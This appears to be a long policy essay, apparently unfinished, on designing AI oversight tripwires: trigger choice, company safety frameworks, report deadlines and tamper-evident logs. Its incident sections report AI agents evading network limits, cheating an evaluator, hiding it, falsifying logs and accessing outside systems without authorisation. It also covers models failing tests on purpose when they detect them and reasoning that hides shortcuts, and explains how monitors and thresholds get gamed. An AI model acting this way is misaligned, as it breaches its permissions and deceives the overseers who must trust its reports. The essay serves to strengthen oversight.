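# Designing AI Oversight Tripwires That No Single Party Can Switch Off

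## What an oversight tripwire is and who can disable one today

An oversight tripwire is a rule, set in advance, that requires a specified response to a specified sign of danger in an artificial intelligence system. The rules discussed here apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a few companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train and run. The sign might be a test result suggesting that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and the response might range from notifying a government to halting training. The reason to set the rule early is that the moment of danger is a bad time to write one. By then the company has already spent money on the model, its rivals are close behind, and the evidence is usually open to argument.

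Most tripwires in force today are promises AI companies have made about their own conduct. Each company can usually rewrite its promises, and it also runs the tests and decides what the results mean.

### Five parts and four parties

A tripwire has five parts, and each can fail while the other four work. Take a rule about models that could coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon:

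- Measurement. Somebody tests the model. The observation that comes out, such as a test score, is the trigger.
- Threshold. This is the level at which the trigger counts as met, for example a score as good as a human expert's.
- Record. Somebody writes the result down where others can find it later.
- Decision. Somebody rules on whether the trigger has reached the threshold. The same person may also be able to grant an override, which cancels or delays the response even though it has.
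- Response. The thing that must follow actually happens: the release stops, or stricter safeguards go in.

An oversight tripwire involves four roles, and one organisation can fill more than one of them. The developer trains and runs the model. The monitor, which can be a person, a body or a piece of software, watches continuously for the trigger. The auditor is an outside body that checks whether the developer's and monitor's claims are true. The regulator is the public authority that can make any of this compulsory. Developers commonly act as their own monitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's and systems' use of its models.

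### From if-then commitments to company frameworks

Holden Karnofsky set out the idea at length in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment or development until it does. Karnofsky called X a "tripwire capability".

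In his worked example, the user is a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also keep the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

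Nobody can run a conclusive test of whether a model has this capability, because it would involve releasing weapons. Developers use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology. A poor score on an easy test is decent evidence that the danger is far off, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model has the capability. Karnofsky therefore proposed a buffer, in which developers act when the tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived.

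By mid-2024 three companies had published frameworks of this kind. OpenAI ruled out deploying models whose risk remained "high" after safeguards and further developing those whose risk remained "critical". Anthropic promised to pause as needed to keep its commitments. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels but left the safeguards for each to be chosen case by case. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, eleven companies besides Anthropic now have such a framework, and the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

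Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he wrote that companies would keep racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that the scheme would need outside auditors and regulation in the long run. He thought regulation based on tested commitments might be possible in about two years. About a year and a half later, he was leading the rewrite of the best-known of these commitments.

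### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause training or deployment if it lacked those measures.

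For a while the rule did some of what its designers wanted. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include software filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it credits the policy with pushing it to build them. That same month it changed the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, saying the threats in question did not warrant including them. Earlier, Anthropic recorded in its log of the policy's versions that it had finished one round of tests three days late and then extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change, but each time the company itself judged whether the reason was good enough.

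Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were ambiguous too, partly because stronger models arrive before such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels looked out of reach for a single company. For example, the research organisation RAND describes its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

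A collective action problem underlies these, and Anthropic made it central to its case in the policy. If one developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic was still making a version of this argument in June, when it called for a way for developers to slow down or pause together and warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

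Williams and Freund give a further reason, which may be the most important one for anyone designing a tripwire. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or a pause. Any tripwire has this problem if the party that would pay for the response also decides whether it has been triggered. Karnofsky made a related complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. He added that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and did not think catastrophic risk from current systems was high.

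The critics' main reply was about trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Williams and Freund argued instead that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have moved governments to act. They argued that a published report concluding that risk is unacceptably high will not have that effect if the company carries on anyway.

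Williams and Freund nevertheless came round to a mildly favourable view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. That seems fair as a judgement on candour, but it doesn't help with the design problem, because the old promise and the new honesty both depended on the same few people. Semafor quoted a board member's remark that the company would no longer be tying itself "to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who relied on his crew to keep him tied.

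Three things replaced the commitment. First, Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the more demanding safeguards are among the recommendations. Second, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as public but not binding, and it grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, records that in October 2026 the company judged, from its own comparison, that it had completed a goal on finding weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months early. Third, every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains its reasons for going ahead. Outside experts must review the report in certain cases.

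### Clauses about competitors

The old commitment contained an escape clause, so it was never as firm as it sounded. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Karnofsky had recommended clauses of this type in the Carnegie Endowment primer so that careful developers would not fall behind careless ones.

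Before Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic began from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals lagged. It now begins from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk.

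Neither promise to delay applies if even one rival is close behind and has poor safeguards, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe. Anthropic judges for itself how close and how careless its rivals are, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know. It remains free to pause when neither promise applies, and has written that it would strongly consider doing so.

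### Who can disable each part

Someone can disable a tripwire without touching a switch. The table below shows who can disable each of the five parts under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. In the table, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees that Anthropic set up as part of its own governance.

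| Part | Way to disable it | Who can do so | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Do not measure, or test late or weakly | The developer, whose own experts assess the risks | Risk Reports at least every six months; a roughly yearly outside check on procedure |
| Threshold | Redefine the threshold | The developer: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them | The Board must consult the Trust; the company must publish the change |
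| Record | Do not report, or redact | The developer, which chooses the redactions | At least 200 employees see the full report; the company must disclose that it made each redaction; outside review in some cases |
| Decision | Grant a waiver | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Board and the Trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on the risks that rivals already pose |
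| Response | Ignore the result | The developer | Publicity, and staff who report breaches |

The developer appears in every row. The other parties can also do damage, mostly by omission. A monitor can skip a test, an auditor can approve a thin report, and a regulator can file the report and do nothing. But under this policy, none of them can make the response happen. The checks in the last column have some force, particularly over what goes on the record, because outside reviewers may publish their disagreements and the Trust can ask for a review. The Trust's independence is limited, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

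Anthropic routinely redefines its thresholds. It revised the policy four times in the four and a half months after version 3.0, and three of those revisions changed the wording of a threshold. Two of those three dealt with the threshold for automated research and development, which is met, roughly, when AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. In July the company specified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it much faster than it would otherwise be.

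On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the automated research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders could not fully check the forecasts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read the unredacted August Risk Report and calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. It thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

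Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The policy's planned measures are security research, fuller logging of the company's AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and of its safeguards, and reports on all of these. Then, on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it, and that the company might extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead described the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

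The company narrowed a threshold before declaring it met, then slowed down although it was not bound to. That counts against the most cynical reading of version 3.0. But no outside party could have used the policy to demand the six-week slowdown, and none can use it to stop Anthropic from cutting it short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he himself proposes legislation that would include compulsory testing, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's.

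### The design goal

The aim is a tripwire whose response no single party can prevent, hide or cancel. Even if any one of the developer, the monitor, the auditor and the regulator does whatever it likes, including nothing, the response should still follow as long as the other three do their jobs and the trigger has actually reached the threshold. People outside should also be able to tell that the response was due. "Prevent" covers the measurement and the threshold, "hide" covers the record, and "cancel" covers the decision and the response. Doing nothing has to count as an attack because withholding a report is the easiest way to stall a rule that depends on one.

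This goal is deliberately weaker than requiring a tripwire that nobody can ever cancel, because thresholds can be wrong. Anthropic once had a threshold for models able to replicate and adapt on their own, and reaching it would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned it into a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that the abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3. If it was right, as it may well have been, a rule that nobody could change would have locked in a mistaken threshold. Under this goal, the company could still have made the change, but only with the agreement of at least one other party.

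Preventing any single party from switching off a tripwire does not solve the collective action problem. A tripwire that binds one developer perfectly still leaves its rivals free to continue, and the burden of a pause falls on the developer that is bound. In version 3.4, Anthropic concludes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. A design can also meet the goal in full and still fail to produce the response if several parties act together, for example if the developer and the auditor agree to call a dangerous result harmless.

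## Choosing triggers that are hard to redefine or starve of data

If a tripwire depends on a number that only the developer produces, the developer can stop producing it. If the threshold uses words such as "significant", the developer can also decide afterwards what they mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used terms like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

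The table compares five kinds of trigger on the points that matter for the design goal.

| Trigger | Who produces the number | Who else can reproduce it | How early it comes | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The developer, from its own records | The owner of the chips, roughly | Before training starts | Leave some stages out of the count; get more capability from less computation |
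| Capability test result | The developer, sometimes an outside evaluator | Anyone with the model, the test and the same budget | During training, if somebody tests then | Test weakly; reword the threshold |
| Incident | Whoever notices it, usually the developer | Victims and investigators, in part | Late, often after harm | Search less; class the event as minor |
| Safeguard failure | The developer's security and monitoring staff | Outside testers, if the developer lets them in | Once safeguards are running | Attack its own safeguards half-heartedly; lose the signal |
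| Missed report | The calendar | Anyone with the list of due dates | At the deadline | Send an empty report; lengthen the interval |

### Training computation

Computation is the easiest of these to quantify. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter (a learned number in the model) for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer knows this figure before training starts, and whoever owns the chips can check it roughly from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Metering on the chips could make this check much more precise.

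The amount of computation used to train a model is a weak measure of its danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the developers' own industry body, calls computation an imperfect proxy. Better algorithms can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, while evaluators waste time on harmless models above it. The counting rules also leave room for interpretation, so a developer might leave out the computation used to generate training data, or to train a larger model that the smaller one was trained to imitate.

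The Forum recommends using computation only as a first filter, which seems right. A declared training run can set the date from which the developer must provide test results, and other triggers can apply after that.

### Capability tests, and two models in April 2026

Test results indicate danger more directly, and according to the Frontier Model Forum they have become the most common basis for thresholds in company frameworks. An outsider with access to the model can also repeat a test. But a result can trigger action only if someone has already set a threshold for it.

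*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two models released in April 2026 on the same cyber test, TLO, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" under its framework, added safeguards and launched a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of the policy had listed cyberattacks as a category whose threshold was still undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic could still choose to take precautions with Mythos Preview.

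Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models firmly. The 95 percent confidence interval around 2 in 10 runs from about 3 to 56 percent, and the interval around 6 in 10 runs from about 26 to 88 percent. An earlier report by Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 3 completions in 10 attempts for Mythos Preview. But both models could finish the attack, which no model from before 2026 had managed.

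Anterola and colleagues base a proposed common minimum on that change. Every developer would have to adopt stronger safeguards once its model completes the attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The rule fixes the harness, the software that runs the model through the test, and sets the budget at 100 million tokens. Without a fixed budget, a developer that wanted a score of zero could stop the test early. Performance improved by up to 59 percent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

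Their statistical condition is meant to keep one noisy result from deciding the matter, but it doesn't. It requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval (a standard exact interval for a proportion) to lie above zero, which happens whenever there is at least one success, however many attempts there were. A dangerous model therefore goes undetected only if every attempt fails. If its true success rate is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of scoring zero in 10 attempts, and about a 5 percent chance in 60. They are right that the rule must fix the number of attempts in advance.

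Thresholds defined in words leave much more room for reinterpretation. Anthropic's policy has one for models that significantly help capable teams make novel chemical or biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues report that, in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, the company wrote that "many models already" provide such help if the wording is taken at face value. It did not treat the threshold as crossed, explaining that this literal reading missed the risk it cared about and that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but it decided what the threshold meant after seeing the model.

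A numerical test avoids that problem, but the model may recognise it as a test. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) covers a July assessment by a United Nations scientific panel that discusses "evaluation awareness", where models behave better when they detect a test. A second measurer helps little if it runs the same test.

### Incidents, and the wait for harm

An incident is a real event, so nobody can dismiss it as an artefact of testing. But it is a late trigger, and current law delays it further. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined reporting rules as they stood in April 2026 and found that, in most cases, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's AI Act both require developers to report only after harm has occurred.

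Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage. All four of the AI Act's categories of serious incident require that harm has occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues found only one clause that applies without confirmed harm. It is in SB 53 and covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls.

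These definitions fit AI badly because different people see the cause and the harm. The developer can see that its model has helped someone work on a weapon, but any attack happens elsewhere, and the people who see it may not know that a model was involved. The developer sees the hazard first but has the least incentive to report it.

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations handle a similar problem by naming specific diseases. A country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza that infects people, so no official has to judge how bad the outbreak is or wait for deaths. Gomez and colleagues propose an equivalent list for AI: assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. They would reserve the list for cases where there is little time to intervene, inaction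 would probably lead to severe and irreversible harm, and no single party can see both the cause and the result.

They tested their full criteria, which include this list, on ten incidents. Five warranted international escalation, two an alert and three no international response. One of the three was an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a role. Even with a named-event trigger, somebody still has to establish that the event took place.

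Developers can also keep incidents below a threshold by counting them one at a time. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, instead requires a firm to add together computer failures that share a root cause. DORA's thresholds are also lower and easier to test, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

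A case from May to July 2026 shows that people can see a sign without understanding it. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that should have stayed separate. The agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps.

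*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers at OpenAI saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A tripwire triggered by a specific event, such as any unauthorised network connection by an agent under test, could have gone off in May, at least two months before one that required harm or an understanding of what was happening. Such connections are probably common and mostly harmless, so the response should be limited to notifying an outside evaluator and setting a deadline for the developer to explain what happened.

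The agents in this case also falsified their own activity logs, so a trigger should rely on records that the monitored system cannot write. METR investigated afterwards as an outside party, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes that investigation as brief and limited to specific questions, well short of a search for root causes.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Those cases went unnoticed until somebody looked for them, so a count of incidents partly measures how hard the developer searches. A rule that uses such a count should specify which records the developer must search, and how often.

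A trigger should also cover incidents that somebody stopped in time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in a press release for its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that halting the incident it covered gives no assurance of control over more capable systems. Aviation investigators examine near misses without assigning blame, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires developers to report them.

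### Safeguard failures, and signals lost by accident

Some dangerous models are acceptable as long as their safeguards work, so a failing safeguard is a sign of danger. Stelling and colleagues describe a measurement, with its own threshold, for each half of an if-then commitment. The key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, and the key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work.

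How good the safeguards must be depends on how much harm they have to prevent. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the yearly number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success, then subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI. For a model at the level of Mythos Preview with open public access, they estimate about $68 billion a year in added harm from cyberattacks. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would mean cutting criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what open access gives them.

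That 1.5 percent is not ready for use as a threshold, because the underlying estimate of global cybercrime losses ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion and the other inputs are mostly assumptions. But the calculation does show that an auditor would need to know how often false identities pass the customer checks, how often misuse escapes the monitoring, and how often users get around the model's refusals. The developer holds nearly all of this data. An outside tester can attack the safeguards independently, but only with the developer's permission.

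A developer can also accidentally destroy a signal that a safeguard relies on. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, an October 2026 post on Google's model (Dragan and Popa, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning too, and the model learned to stop mentioning shortcuts.

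The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation. It was a small run and not part of any production model.

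A tripwire that counted openly discussed shortcuts would have recorded a 61 percent improvement while the behaviour got worse. Google could see the problem only because it had a second measurement, taken from the solutions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports a similar error in about 8 percent of the training episodes for Mythos Preview, and describes it as at least the second independent incident at Anthropic.

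A design that relies on such a signal also needs a measurement that does not pass through the same channel. If training rewards or penalises the text that a monitor reads, that should itself count as a safeguard failure, whatever the monitor later reports.

### Missed reports

All the triggers above need somebody to deliver information, so a developer that delivers none never reaches the threshold. A missed-report trigger, or heartbeat, prevents this by counting the threshold as met when a required report misses its deadline. The rule lists which reports are due and when. Trains have long had a similar device that applies the brakes when the driver lets go of a handle.

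Suppose a developer has a test result that would force it to hold back a release, which would cost it C. Under an ordinary reporting rule, it can keep quiet and pay a fine of F if someone finds out, so it does better by staying silent whenever F is less than C. Under a heartbeat, a missing report triggers the same hold on the release, so the developer gains nothing by staying silent. This works only if the consequences of a missing report are at least as severe as those of the worst possible report. If a missing report leads only to a reminder, a developer with something to hide will still withhold the report.

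A heartbeat does not catch a false report, so the other triggers need a second party to take measurements. It catches an empty report only if the rule specifies what the report must contain, such as the model version, the number of attempts and the raw logs.

Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly propose giving each AI agent an expiry date, after which it stops unless a named owner renews it. They compare this to a sunset clause, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it.

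A tripwire that fires when a report is missing will sometimes trip falsely, because reports can be late for innocent reasons. If a developer owes r reports a year and a fraction q of them are innocently late, it will have rq false trips a year on average. Nobody knows q for AI developers, but if it were 1 percent, weekly reports would produce a false trip about every two years for each developer, and daily reports would produce between three and four a year. If a false trip stops a release until the report arrives, a report that is two days late delays the release by two days. Stopping a training run would be far more disruptive, and people would soon start to ignore or override a tripwire that often did so falsely.

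Grace periods help, but they let a dishonest developer stay silent longer. The limit is the interval between reports plus the grace period, or ten days for weekly reports with three days' grace. Anthropic's late round of tests would have tripped a heartbeat with no grace period, though there is no sign that the company was hiding anything. The longer testing interval that followed would have doubled the time it could stay silent. The interval therefore needs as much protection as the threshold.

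Outside evaluators can miss deadlines too. If the developer couldn't release a model without the evaluator's results, the evaluator could block the release by doing nothing. If the release could go ahead anyway, a lazy or captured evaluator could disable the second measurement. The best solution is probably to name a substitute in advance who takes over after a short delay.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish two numbers for each new generation of model. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. They worry about "review debt", where a developer starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the important questions about the last one. They don't treat any ratio between the two numbers as a danger threshold,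 because a review's length doesn't determine its quality.

A completion rule, published in advance, could serve as the trigger. It lists what must be finished before the next step begins, so a missing review holds up the next training run, much as a missing report does under a heartbeat. Developers could cheat by starting the building clock late or defining the review too narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that an outside supervisor keep both clocks and the raw timestamps, and publish any change to the counting rules. Until such a supervisor exists, a developer would keep its own clocks and disclose that it does.

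### A worked specification

The example below is for cyberattacks, and its numbers are illustrative. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed TLO in April, so it is probably too easy for the strongest models of late 2026. The rule therefore uses a harder network.

- Quantity. The number of complete attacks in 60 attempts on a simulated network that no released model has yet completed. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens and uses the same harness. The developer supplies its strongest version of the model, with refusals switched off.
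- Measurer. The developer runs the test before it first uses the model internally, and every eight weeks after that.
- Second measurer. An outside evaluator runs 60 attempts of its own on the same version of the model, using a private variant of the network. If it drops out, a named substitute has two weeks to take over.
- Threshold. One complete attack, in either set of attempts.
- Deadline. Both reports are due 14 days after the test date, with seven days' grace. If the developer has not sent its report by day 21, or has not given the evaluator access to the model, the threshold counts as met.
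- Changes. A change to any of these items needs the agreement of the developer and at least one other party. They publish the old wording, the new wording and the reasons 90 days before the change takes effect. It never applies to a model already in testing.

If the developer cheats on its own attempts, the evaluator's 60 attempts will still catch a model with a true success rate of 5 percent about 95 times in 100. A model with a true rate of 2 percent will go undetected about 30 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent if both the developer and the evaluator are honest. Sixty attempts use up to 6 billion tokens, a small number compared with the trillions in a large training run. With six or seven rounds a year, and 1 percent of the developer's reports late for innocent reasons, those reports would cause a false trip about once in 15 years.

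The private variant makes it harder to train a model for the test, but both measurers could still underestimate a model that recognises any such network as a test and deliberately fails. An evaluator could look for deliberate failure by comparing the results with the model's performance on ordinary security work, or by reading its reasoning if training has not made that reasoning unreliable as evidence.

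The rule on changes addresses a weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in existing frameworks. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a change log or a justification, and outsiders could not easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. The rule bars the developer from making either kind of change alone or after seeing the score. If the network becomes too easy for a new generation of models, a replacement must be in force before the old test lapses.

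## Keeping the evidence in a log nobody can quietly rewrite

The cyberattack rule above has many deadlines, so it depends on knowing who wrote what and when. If the developer holds the only copy of the records, it can alter them after a bad score without anyone outside noticing. A transparency log prevents this because it is a list that the operator can add to, but outsiders can detect any later change or deletion.

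### Hashes, trees and proofs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice for these logs, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always produces the same hash, changing one comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

The operator arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, joins the results in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash is left. This last hash, called the tree head, depends on every entry in the log.

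Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so the tree below uses toy two-digit hashes. The hash that joins a left hash x and a right hash y is the last two digits of 3x + 7y. The log has four entries: a test plan, a test result, a waiver and a release notice.

```
                  16                   tree head
              /        \
          69              87
         /  \            /  \
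       21    58        83    34
      plan  result  waiver  release
```

The plan and the result give 3 × 21 + 7 × 58 = 469, and the last two digits make their joint hash 69. The waiver and the release notice give 487, so their joint hash is 87. Combining 69 and 87 the same way gives 816, so the tree head is 16. If someone later edits the result and its hash becomes 59, the joint hash changes from 69 to 76 and the tree head changes to 37, so anyone who wrote down 16 will notice. With only a hundred possible hashes, a cheat could soon find a different result that also hashes to 58, but SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, too many for such a search to succeed in practice.

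The operator signs each tree head with a private key, usually together with the number of entries and the time. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the operator can't later deny having issued that tree head. Transparency.dev's guide *Verifiable data structures* points out that readers still have to keep their own copies of old tree heads. Otherwise the operator could change a record, recalculate the whole tree and present the new head as the original.

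An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the test result and the signed head, 16. She hashes the result herself and gets 58. The operator sends her two more numbers, 21 and 87. She joins 21 and 58 to get 69, then 69 and 87 to get 16, which matches the signed head. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds one level. A log of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels, so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The auditor never sees the other entries, which helps when they are confidential.

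A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains the older one. Suppose she had saved the tree head when the log held only three entries. The waiver had no partner then, so the operator joined its hash to 69, giving 788 and a tree head of 88. To prove that the four-entry log extends the old one, the operator sends 69, 83 and 34. She combines 69 and 83 to get 88, the head she saved. She then combines 83 and 34 to get 87, and 69 and 87 to get 16, the current head. Both heads match, so the first three entries are unchanged.

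### Certificate Transparency

Engineers first used this design on a large scale after a break-in. In 2011 an intruder got into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that signed the certificates browsers check before treating a connection to a website as secure. The intruder issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains that somebody used to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not disclose it, and the news came out only at the end of August, after an Iranian user's browser displayed a warning. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that DigiNotar had kept its log files on the compromised servers and that someone had tampered with them, so the absence of suspicious entries could not prove that nothing had happened.

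Hundreds of authorities could issue a certificate for any website, and the website's owner had no way to find out. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which became an internet standard in 2013. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, where owners can look for certificates in their own names. Chrome has required this logging for all new public certificates since 2018, and Safari and Firefox have similar rules. Chrome requires signed receipts from at least two logs with different operators, so that no single operator can shield a dishonest authority or hold up certificates by going offline.

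In 2015 Google used the logs to find that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated itself and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes. Symantec then found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains nobody had ever registered. Browsers later stopped trusting its certificates.

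The logs did not help much in a more recent case. From February 2024, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 and admitted that its monitoring had failed. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda compares a log without monitoring to a backup that nobody restores.

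Certificate Transparency also relies on promises, since the receipt a browser checks is usually only a log's signed commitment to add the certificate within a day. In newer systems, Valsorda explains, the reader's software checks an inclusion proof before accepting anything. Google's log of packages for the Go programming language works this way, and a tripwire log should too.

### Split views and witnesses

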